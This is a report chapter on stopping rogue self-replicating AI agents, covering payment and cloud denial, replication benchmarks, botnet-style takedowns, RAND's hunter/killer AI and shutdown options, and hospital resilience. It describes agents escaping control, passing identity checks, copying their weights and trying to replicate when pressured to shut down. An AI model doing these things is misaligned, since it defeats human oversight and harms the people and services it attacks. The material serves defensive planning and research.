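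Cutting off a rogue agent's money is a promising approach because banks and exchanges in most countries must already identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. Stablecoins are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, and the largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, so investigators usually wait until the holder tries to exchange the coins. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability in an AI system, because an agent can easily swap it for other resources, including computing power.

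Refusing service also hurts honest customers when the evidence is wrong. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom are fronts for rogue agents. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand produces about 1,090 alarms, of which only about 8 percent are genuine. Shutting down every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 honest businesses, one of which might run a hospital's appointment system. A milder rule would let flagged customers keep their existing servers running but hold any order for more until a person has reviewed the account. This pre-authorized action would limit an agent's growth without interrupting anyone's existing service.

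Nobody is in charge of all these refusals. A cloud company can close its own accounts, but it cannot make a rival company or a foreign bank do the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that once self-copying agents are loose in an open environment, no party has the authority to shut them down everywhere. Copies may keep running after the organisation that first deployed them believes it has switched them off, and investigators may still trace the copies' actions to that organisation.

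### Identity checks for cloud customers

Cloud companies do not have the same general duty as banks to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) rule for them. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, partly to keep foreign attackers from using American servers against critical infrastructure. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

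Even a finished rule would fit rogue agents imperfectly, because it concerns foreign customers and an agent has no nationality. A provider can check only the person or company named on the account, who may be an accomplice, a victim of identity theft or somebody who doesn't know what the software is doing.

Other American rules concern chips and the countries they go to. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant partly to limit China's access to computing power in data centers abroad, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed that once the department formally rescinded the rule, no American export control would restrict the sale of cloud computing. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits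 the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement that the department would not enforce the rule was itself a rule. The law firm Pillsbury infers that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced.

Some limits on cloud services remain. Kharon, which sells information on sanctions and trade risks, describes May 2025 guidance under which a provider may need a license if it has "knowledge" that a Chinese company's AI work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That test would not cover a few rented servers used to break into a hospital.

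Export controls on chips have moved in both directions since then. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). But guidance from May confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need a license for advanced chips, wherever their offices are, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. These controls may slow a rival state, but they do little about an agent that rents chips already installed in the United States.

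### Tracking chips and identifying agents

Governments could instead track the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. A separate American rule from January 2025 already includes a vetting form for some chip customers, according to Miller & Chevalier, but the form covers the buyer at the time of sale, not where the chip is two years later.

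One method uses the speed of light to check how far away a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometers. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore has left the region. It would not show what the chip is computing, and it does not work on older chips that lack the feature.

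Other proposals would have each agent carry a credential naming the person or company responsible for it, so that services could refuse agents without one. Rogue agents would then have a reason to pass as people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore suggests that cloud services, financial services and online work platforms such as Upwork require either strong identity checks or proof that the customer is human. These requirements would apply to all their customers, including people with good reasons for privacy.

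Investigators can also work backward from the identifiers an agent leaves behind. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, lists those that appear in scams, such as a payment address, a fake legal case number or a bank reference in a fraudulent invoice. If the same payment address appeared in 40 complaints, an exchange would have much better grounds for a freeze than if it appeared in one.

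### An early estimate of how far agents could spread

In 2024, METR studied whether refusals like these would be enough against what it called rogue replication, in which agents earn money and use it to buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from this fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023. Five percent of that is $145 million, so METR evidently assumed a larger worldwide total.

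At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, $145 million pays for about 8,300 data-center chips running all year. An operation of that size would be a large criminal enterprise, but leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of such chips. METR thought basic identity checks would probably not stop agents from buying computing power. It also thought agents might use consumer gaming chips, which it estimated made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for running AI models.

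After consulting experts, METR also doubted that the authorities could find most of the computers if competent agents spread them over many small, hidden clusters. Its researchers disagreed about how large the population of agents would become. More copies can do more work, including staying hidden, but they also need more electricity, payments and helpers, and they leave more victims who complain. Governments would probably restrict chip sales much more tightly after the first serious incident. METR's estimates therefore describe what agents might have been able to do in 2024, before anyone was trying hard to stop them.

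### Replication tests since then

In 2024 this was mostly a thought experiment, but researchers have since tested many of the steps. AISI's RepliBench tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying cloud computing time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

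Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. Passing identity checks is among the first things models are learning to do, which is a problem for anyone who relies on those checks. AISI stresses that the tasks are simpler than real ones and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. An agent on the open internet would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed.

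Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined several of these steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Given one instruction, an agent had to break into a machine with a planted flaw, copy a full AI model to it and start the model running. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6 percent of the attempts it did not refuse, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81 percent. AISI's reassurance about real conditions predates Opus 4.6.

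The Claude models could not copy themselves because their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay on Anthropic's computers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a downloadable model, instead. A strong hosted model can therefore start a group of copies that its developer cannot switch off. Closing the account stops the hosted model, but each copy runs independently.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, started in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. In a separate experiment with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

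The targets were easy, each with a single simple flaw and no defenses. Each machine in the chain between countries also had a data-center chip able to run the model. The hospital's laptops lack such a chip, as do most machines that ordinary malware infects, so an agent that spreads by breaking in can reach far fewer machines than a virus that runs on anything. In Page's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert judged self-replication probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords, but saw it as a warning of where those threats are heading.

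Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a reason for stricter safeguards, then as a "checkpoint", and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. Cloud companies and banks therefore cannot assume that a developer will delay a model because it has learned to copy itself.

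### Rogue agents inside an AI company

An agent that starts inside an AI company does not need outside suppliers, because its developer already has the chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR used the companies' most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. A company that suspected such a deployment and investigated actively could probably have ended it.

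METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 fits that expectation quite well, since the company's first repairs contained them for only about a day. But when responders finally moved to shut the agents down, they needed only hours, because OpenAI owned the machines and did not need a court order or a foreign government's help.

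METR acknowledges that its assessment has limits. Companies could leave the process without anyone knowing, and could remove private information from the published report. METR also sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A hospital can learn nothing from the finding about agents started by careless developers who did not take part.

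### How much removal is enough

Defenders do not have to find every copy at once to make a population of agents shrink. Suppose the number of copies grows by a fraction b each month, and defenders then remove a share s of them. A population that starts the month at N ends it at

N × (1 + b) × (1 − s)

If a population of rogue agents grows by a fraction b each month and defenders remove a fraction s of the copies, the population shrinks when (1 − s)(1 + b) is below 1, which means s must exceed b / (1 + b). If the population grows by 25 percent a month, defenders have to remove more than 20 percent of the copies each month. If it doubles every month, they have to remove more than half.

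| Monthly growth | Monthly removal | 1,000 copies become, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | About 4,100 |
| 25% | 20% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 30% | About 200 |
| 100% | 40% | About 8,900 |
| 100% | 60% | About 70 |

Providers can raise s by closing rogue agents' existing accounts and lower b by refusing new ones. Even a check that stops only some applications can be useful, because slower growth reduces the share that defenders must remove. If stricter checks cut monthly growth from 100 percent to 25 percent, that share falls from a half to a fifth.

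The formula assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove, which can be badly misleading. If some copies are harder to remove, defenders have to meet the threshold for each group separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies run on rented servers, where defenders remove 60 percent a month, and 100 run on private machines, where they remove 5 percent. Both groups grow by 25 percent a month. Defenders at first remove 54.5 percent of all copies a month, well above the 20 percent that the formula requires. The total falls to about 255 by the fourth month, then starts rising again. After a year there are nearly 800 copies, almost all of them on private machines.

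How fast a rogue agent spreads may also depend on how defenders remove its copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps shrinking the services an agent runs, to see whether the agent responds by copying itself elsewhere. Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under this kind of operational pressure. If cutting off some copies makes the others spread faster, defenders do better to close many accounts on the same day than a few each week.

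### What botnet seizures achieved

Police and companies have tried this against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. They usually seize the servers that send the commands, or the web addresses that the infected machines use to find those servers.

| Botnet | Action | Time until new activity |
|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | The FBI and its partners took control of the network in June 2014 | About five weeks for a new version; the original network never recovered |
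| TrickBot | Microsoft used a court order to disable servers in October 2020 | A few weeks |
| Emotet | Police in eight countries seized its servers in January 2021 | About ten months |
| QakBot | The FBI and its partners took over its servers in August 2023 | Between three and four months |

The action against TrickBot is a good test of the removal formula. Microsoft began with a list of 69 servers, and the operators tried to add 59 more as they lost the old ones. That is growth of 86 percent in less than two weeks, so the formula requires removing more than 46 percent of the servers over the same period. Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94 percent. But the operators survived with their software and skills, and were soon releasing new versions. The formula predicts a decline only while the removal continues.

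So the seizures mostly gave defenders time. Emotet came back after ten months, but its absence greatly helped the hospitals it would otherwise have infected. Defenders can use such a break to install patches. Seizures can also make crime less profitable. The QakBot operation took about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from the operators.

Some differences between rogue agents and botnets help the agents, and others help defenders. An infected computer in a botnet usually does nothing new without commands, so seizing a few servers can halt a botnet of hundreds of thousands of machines. Each copy of an agent carries its own model and can continue alone, so defenders have to stop every copy. But a capable agent needs expensive chips, while a botnet can run on cheap home equipment. The botnets above also returned because people rebuilt them. If a rogue agent has no human backers, nobody will restart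 it once every copy is gone, but a single surviving copy might start others.

### Where refusal does not reach

Privately owned hardware is the most serious limit on denying compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a dangerous model's weights are released or stolen, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible, because today's leading models are small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities might still keep them from spreading, but verifying that no other copies existed would be extremely difficult. Stronger identity checks at cloud companies would not stop somebody who already has both the weights and the chips.

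National borders are another limit, because a court order binds only companies within the court's reach. A hosting company elsewhere may ignore it, and the government there may tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. Other countries can block the company's traffic or keep it out of the banking system, but this takes far longer than closing an account and also hurts the company's honest customers.

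Governments could cut off infrastructure as well as individual accounts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) identifies what an uncontrolled AI would depend on to survive at global scale, including data centers, networks and electricity. It also grades the responses by severity. The mildest class includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down parts of the network and denying access to computing infrastructure, with several countries acting together. In the most severe class, governments would switch off critical infrastructure such as electric power and accept catastrophic damage to avoid something worse.

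All but the mildest of these measures begin to resemble the attack they are meant to stop. A hospital probably needs electricity more than the agent does, and it has less choice about where to get it. Gruetzemacher adds that if governments restore service before eliminating the agent, they face the original problem again, since dormant copies may have survived on scattered devices.

### Which opponents this stops

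Denial works best against a rogue agent that nobody supports, because the agent has to earn or steal everything it uses, and every purchase gives some company a chance to refuse. Today's agents would probably struggle to spread faster than a serious effort by cloud companies and banks could shut them down, though AISI's results suggest that this depends on the companies improving their checks as models get better at passing them. A few copies on private machines might survive for a long time, and whether that is tolerable depends on what they can do.

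A criminal gang is harder to cut off, because its members can sign contracts, own computers and move to another country. Freezing its payments and seizing its servers make each attack more expensive, and may make the hospital not worth attacking. Like the botnets, the gang is likely to come back unless someone arrests its members. A reckless developer with a large data center is easier to deal with if its government is willing to act, because the data center's location is known.

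A state that runs agents in its own data centers can ignore nearly all of these measures. Export controls may leave it with fewer or older chips, but no bank or hosting company can switch off the ones it already has. Against such a state, a hospital depends on its own defenses and on whatever its government can achieve through diplomacy or threats.

Very little of this work requires an autonomous defensive agent. Software can compare accounts, match payment records and temporarily hold suspicious orders under rules that people approved beforehand. Investigators, judges and company staff decide the rest. Above all, they lack authority across borders and a duty to check customers, which a more autonomous AI system would not give them.

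People can also review suspensions fast enough, as long as the agents multiply slowly. At 25 percent a month, a population of agents grows by about 0.03 percent in the hour it takes somebody to review a suspension. If each copy made another every 54 minutes, the pace of the chain that Air and colleagues ran, the population would more than double in that hour. A day of such growth would pass before most courts opened, though it could not last, because the supply of poorly defended machines with suitable chips would run out.

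## Hunting and removing an agent that has spread

Banks and cloud companies can refuse to serve a rogue agent, but they can't delete a copy already running on a hospital's own server. Somebody has to find and remove that copy, perhaps before the hospital knows it is there. Police have done this with ordinary malware for years, using software that fits the definition of a bounded tool.

### Deleting malware with a judge's permission

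In early 2021, several groups of hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email for organisations. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let an outsider control a server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March, and owners removed the scripts from thousands of computers, but hundreds of scripts remained at the end of the month. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI got court permission to remove one group's remaining scripts. It used each script to send the server a command to delete that script. The FBI (2021) warned companies that it had not repaired the flaws or looked for anything else the hackers had installed.

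The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, from December 2023, gives the legal basis for a later operation against the KV Botnet. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had infected hundreds of old home and small-office routers with this malware and were using them to disguise attacks on other American targets. Federal rules normally limit where a judge's search warrant applies, but one judge can approve remote searches in many districts if hackers have damaged computers in five or more of them. The FBI asked to send commands to the routers at any hour over 14 days, and to delay telling the owners until afterwards.

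The operation against PlugX, another program used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, took much longer. A French security company found the server that controlled it in September 2023, and French police had taken over the control system by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the malware's own deletion command, and the Justice Department obtained nine warrants to use it between August 2024 and January 2025. Ten other countries needed their own legal arrangements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that operators in those countries sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 internet addresses.

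Two more operations took place in 2026. In April, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset routers that Russian military intelligence was using to steal passwords. The routers were in more than 23 states, and iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts their number in the thousands. In November, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) described the removal of malware that had helped criminals attack at least 44 American victims with ransomware.

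| Target | Machines cleaned | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, 2021 | Hundreds | Six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws |
| KV Botnet, 2023 | Hundreds of routers | Warrant about six months after a public warning about the hackers |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 American computers and networks | First American warrant 11 months after the discovery of the control server |
| Russian-controlled routers, 2026 | Thousands, according to iTnews | About eight months after the hacking became widespread |
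| Gootloader, 2026 | Over 100 servers | About eight years after the first infections |

### What an agent would make harder

In the Exchange, KV Botnet and PlugX operations, the FBI could use the hackers' own malware to delete the malware. For example, it could send a deletion command to the KV Botnet, and routers without the malware would not respond. In the April 2026 operation, the FBI entered the routers by the same method the Russians had used, according to iTnews. A rogue agent may not have a deletion command, and a capable one would probably check who was giving it orders and try to block the route it had used to get in.

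The FBI's targets also stayed fixed. It tested its KV Botnet command on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the botnet, to make sure the command deleted only the malware. The Exchange scripts all had different names, which made them harder for owners to find, but the ones the FBI deleted were in the same folder on each server. An agent could hide each copy differently and move it when defenders got close to finding it, and testing a separate removal method for every copy would take far too long.

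Speed is a more general problem. Eleven months passed between the discovery of the PlugX server and the first American warrant, and a population of agents growing by 25 percent a month would become about 12 times as large in that time. Investigators could surely move faster in an emergency, but they would still need to test a removal command before sending it to a hospital, because a command that safely cleans an office computer might stop the server that carries laboratory results.

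An agent's size helps defenders, because a large model and the powerful chip needed to run it quickly are much harder to hide than a script. The smaller model that copied itself between countries in the experiment by Air and colleagues has 27 billion weights, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue more generally that even a superintelligent system would be subject to the limits of computation and physics. But an agent could keep its model on a few private machines and leave only small scripts on the thousands it controls.

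Removal also has to last. After a 2024 operation, the Justice Department warned that a router's owner could undo the FBI's protection by resetting the device without changing its default password. Attackers can also build a replacement. The Russian group Sandworm lost a botnet to an American operation in 2018, and the botnet's apparent successor emerged as early as June 2019, according to the Justice Department.

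American law might need changes as well. The exception for remote searches covers investigations of a particular crime, and the FBI's affidavit relied on a provision that punishes "whoever" knowingly sends harmful code. It is unclear how a judge would apply that to an agent nobody was directing. Prosecutors might be able to point to a reckless developer, but they would first have to identify that developer.

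### A worm that repaired computers

A program that spreads by itself could clean machines much faster than investigators with warrants can. Somebody tried this in August 2003, while the Blaster worm was infecting Windows computers around the world. A second worm, Welchia, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then scanned for more computers to infect. Its author programmed it to delete itself the following year.

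Welchia caused serious disruption of its own because it searched for new machines by sending test messages to huge numbers of addresses, and the traffic overwhelmed networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems. If a hospital had 500 infected computers and each sent 200 test messages a second, its network would have to carry 100,000 extra messages a second, even though no single computer was doing anything remarkable.

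Welchia failed because its author gave it a narrow task but no effective limit on where it went or how much traffic it created. Excessive intelligence was not the cause, since Welchia did not plan or learn. The FBI limited both by sending commands only to infected machines and stopping when the warrant expired.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers whether self-spreading programs could nevertheless be worth using in an extreme emergency. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks only at measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own. He therefore leaves out cutting power to particular data centers, though he thinks this would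 still be an important part of any overall response.

One of Vermeer's options is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would spread through computers and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue agent. They would need to break into machines, stay there, and modify themselves to survive in new environments. Ideally, they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the rogue agent might find and use it.

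The vermin would also take computing power from everyone else. Suppose a server divides its processor time equally among its programs, and a laboratory program and a rogue agent each get half. If eight vermin programs arrive, each of the ten gets a tenth, so the laboratory program loses as much as the agent does. An agent that controls the server could lose less by closing the vermin or giving itself priority.

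Vermeer's other option is "hunter/killer AI", which would search for copies of the rogue agent and delete them. It too would have to break into machines and stay on them. It would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing power, while remaining under human control or reliably sharing human aims.

He considers the break-in requirement realistic because the rogue would presumably already have similar abilities. But the defenders may not have them, for instance if the rogue came from another country's laboratory. He also notes that the digital vermin would fail if the rogue had protected its machines against further intrusion. Even Welchia tried to patch the flaw it came through, so a capable agent would probably do the same.

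### Power and control

Vermeer's main concern is that a hunter may need the rogue's independence to defeat it, and that this independence might let the hunter escape its owners' control. He considers pairing the hunter with a guardrail AI, similar in purpose to Bengio's, but worries that the guardrail would restrict the hunter too much.

For example, if the government forbids its hunter to touch medical equipment, the rogue agent can hide on a hospital's laboratory server. If the hunter must ask before entering each new network, the rogue can move while the hunter waits for permission. If engineers forbid the hunter to modify itself, the rogue can study one copy and learn to avoid every copy.

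A hunt could still succeed under some of these limits. Hospital staff know where the laboratory server is, so they could inspect it themselves while the hunter searched the office computers. The rogue has constraints too, since it has to avoid notice and keep finding machines. Vermeer says that power and control may conflict, but no experiment has yet measured how much less effective particular limits would make a hunter. Companies are working on ways to shut down hostile AI, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

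Vermeer also notes that the hunter's owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue has to gather computing power from scattered machines and get past their defenses. If a rogue had the roughly 8,300 chips that fraud might pay for in the earlier estimate, and a government lent its hunter 100,000, the hunter would have about 12 times as many. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits that keep the hunter under control, provided that capability depends on computing power in practice.

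Much of the hunter's work could benefit from practice against a captured copy of the rogue. Defenders could run thousands of simulated attacks on it without releasing anything, much as researchers practised against KataGo until they found a weakness. This helps less on an infected machine, where the rogue may control the operating system and can refuse the hunter's requests or falsify the results. The rogue could also disconnect the machine from the network, which would keep the hunter out but would also stop the rogue from using that machine to attack others or send out copies.

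### Whether a hunter is still a tool

Vermeer calls both kinds of program "tool AI", which he defines as narrow AI whose agency people have removed or restricted. That label is hard to reconcile with what he requires of the programs. Digital vermin would copy and change themselves, so people could not know in advance what a later generation would do. A hunter would choose its own steps against an adapting opponent, on machines nobody had listed beforehand. The hunter would therefore have open-ended agency on the four-level scale, even if its only goal were to delete one program.

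A hunter's narrow goal makes it less worrying than an agent with broad ambitions, but doesn't settle when it should stop. If it must eliminate every copy of the rogue agent, it has a reason to search every computer and to resist being switched off early. A better instruction would be to search a named set of networks for 14 days and then stop, as the FBI proposed for the KV Botnet.

A bounded version could leave out self-copying. An AI system in a government data center would study captured copies and propose a removal command. Engineers would test the command, a judge would approve the list of networks, and ordinary software would send the command to them. The system might be an agent inside the data center, like the agents that search for software flaws, but it would produce only a command that people could examine. This would be slower than a hunter that spreads by itself. It would be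 good enough against a rogue agent that changes every few weeks, but it could fail if the agent changes every few minutes.

A hunter that copies itself would also have to be removed afterwards. Suppose a government releases 100,000 copies and later sends a signal that stops 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 100 can still break into computers and stay there, and one of them could spread again.

### Shutting down the internet

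An internet shutdown would be meant to keep the rogue agent's copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines ways to shut down the internet through the routing system, the address system and the cables.

About 200,000 separate networks use the internet's routing system to reach one another. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of those companies are outside the United States, so the US government couldn't simply order them to. A capable rogue agent might also set up other routes through machines it controlled.

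The address system, which turns names into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack because it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. But many networks keep copies of the information, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day. A rogue agent that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need names.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but it has too many parts to shut them all down. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellite links and private cables would still carry some of the rest, and a rogue agent might need only a little bandwidth.

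None of these measures would delete any copies of the rogue agent. They would also interrupt payments, public safety systems and much else, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. A hunter would lose its connection to the data centers that give it an advantage. Vermeer therefore suggests that a shutdown might come after a hunter has finished, to keep any surviving copies from spreading.

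### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme measure Vermeer considers is exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics over a wide area. Near the strongest part of the pulse, the field could reach 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long.

That could destroy an unprotected device, but buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, so the same wire would pick up about 50 volts. Many large data centers are in buildings that may offer good protection, so the pulse might do more damage to a hospital, and to the power lines that supply it, than to the computers running the rogue. Nobody can test how well the pulse would work without setting one off.

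The number of weapons needed is another obstacle. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting the power to a data center or region would usually be better, if defenders know where the rogue agent is.

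He finds the AI options more promising than the pulse or the shutdown, though highly speculative. He also concludes that governments should agree on responses before a crisis, and that preventing such a rogue matters most because there is no reliable way to counter one.

### Deciding without knowing who is attacking

RAND has also tested how officials and analysts might choose among responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different groups over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each group had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. About a third of the participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

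In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

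Participants' preferred response in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to close off networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it to help close off networks.

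The harm done by a week of uncertainty depends on how fast the agents multiply. At 25 percent a month, the population grows by about 5 percent in a week, but if it doubles every day, it becomes 128 times as large. The week in the exercise may be realistic. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, although it had their records on its own computers. An outside government might need longer, especially if the agents were trying to frame another country.

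Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was attacking, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps while investigators were still looking for the attacker.

Once participants in every group knew the attackers were rogue agents, they wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far. The scenario specified that spread, so their pessimism is little evidence of how likely it is. Participants also had no ready-made plan or means of tracing the attack, and RAND intends to test both in later exercises.

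Every group also wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but participants didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. Much of this depends on the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are foreign companies. Governments could prepare with inventories, agreements and physical off switches. A network of hospitals could begin by listing which of its machines can run without a connection.

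## Resilience compared with interdiction

Resilience means limiting the harm an attack does and recovering from it, whether or not anyone stops the attacker. For example, a hospital that knows which of its machines can run without a connection can keep treating patients during an attack it cannot end. Interdiction, such as cutting off an agent's money or deleting its copies, requires someone to find the agent first. Nurses can use paper charts without knowing where the agent is, or even whether the attacker is an agent.

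### How Ireland's hospitals recovered

In 2021, a criminal gang attacked Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). People directed the attack, but hospitals would recover from an autonomous agent's attack in much the same stages. A review the HSE commissioned from the consultancy PwC gives an unusually full timeline.

On 18 March, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer recognized two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but the HSE had set the software to report threats without blocking them. By early May the intruders had reached HSE servers and several hospitals. In the early hours of 14 May they set off ransomware, which encrypts files so that nobody can use them without a key. The HSE then shut down all its computer systems, which kept the ransomware from spreading further but also left staff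 without systems it had not reached.

Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. Six days later the gang handed over the decryption key, although the Irish government had refused to pay. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half its applications by mid-June. It reached 99 percent on 21 September, 130 days after the attack. PwC thought recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time.

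Waiting for human approval hardly slows a recovery that takes months. In March, though, a rule allowing the software to block those two tools might have prevented the whole outage.

### Shortening an outage

Dividing a network limits how much has to be restored after an attack. If a hospital has 1,000 computers on one network with one set of administrator passwords, an intruder who steals those passwords can encrypt all 1,000. If the hospital divides the network into ten separate 100-computer sections, each with its own passwords, an intruder who steals one section's passwords can encrypt only 100 computers, and staff can disconnect that section while the others keep working.

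Offline backups need to be older than the intrusion. The HSE's intruders were inside for eight weeks before they encrypted anything. If a hospital keeps copies for 30 days, every copy may contain an intruder's programs. Its staff can still copy only the patient records onto clean machines, but this takes longer than restoring everything at once.

Manual operation keeps essential services going in the meantime. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual or older ways of working, even if these are inefficient and expensive to maintain. Operators who redesign a system so that it cannot run without AI will find it extremely difficult to deal with an AI failure. For example, a hospital that has replaced its night laboratory staff with software has nobody to call in if the software fails.

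Spare capacity determines how long the effects last after the computers are working again. Suppose a laboratory normally does 1,000 tests a day but can do only 300 by hand. After ten days it has a backlog of 7,000. If it can then do 1,200 a day while 1,000 new requests arrive daily, it needs another 35 days to catch up. If it can do only 1,000, it never catches up, and doctors have to cancel some of the requests.

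Hospitals also need to rehearse recovery. A rehearsal might show that restoring forty servers takes nine days instead of the expected two, or that the only copy of the recovery instructions is on one of those servers. A bounded tool could suggest an order for restoring the servers, and engineers could test that plan on a copy of the network months before they need it.

### Biological attacks

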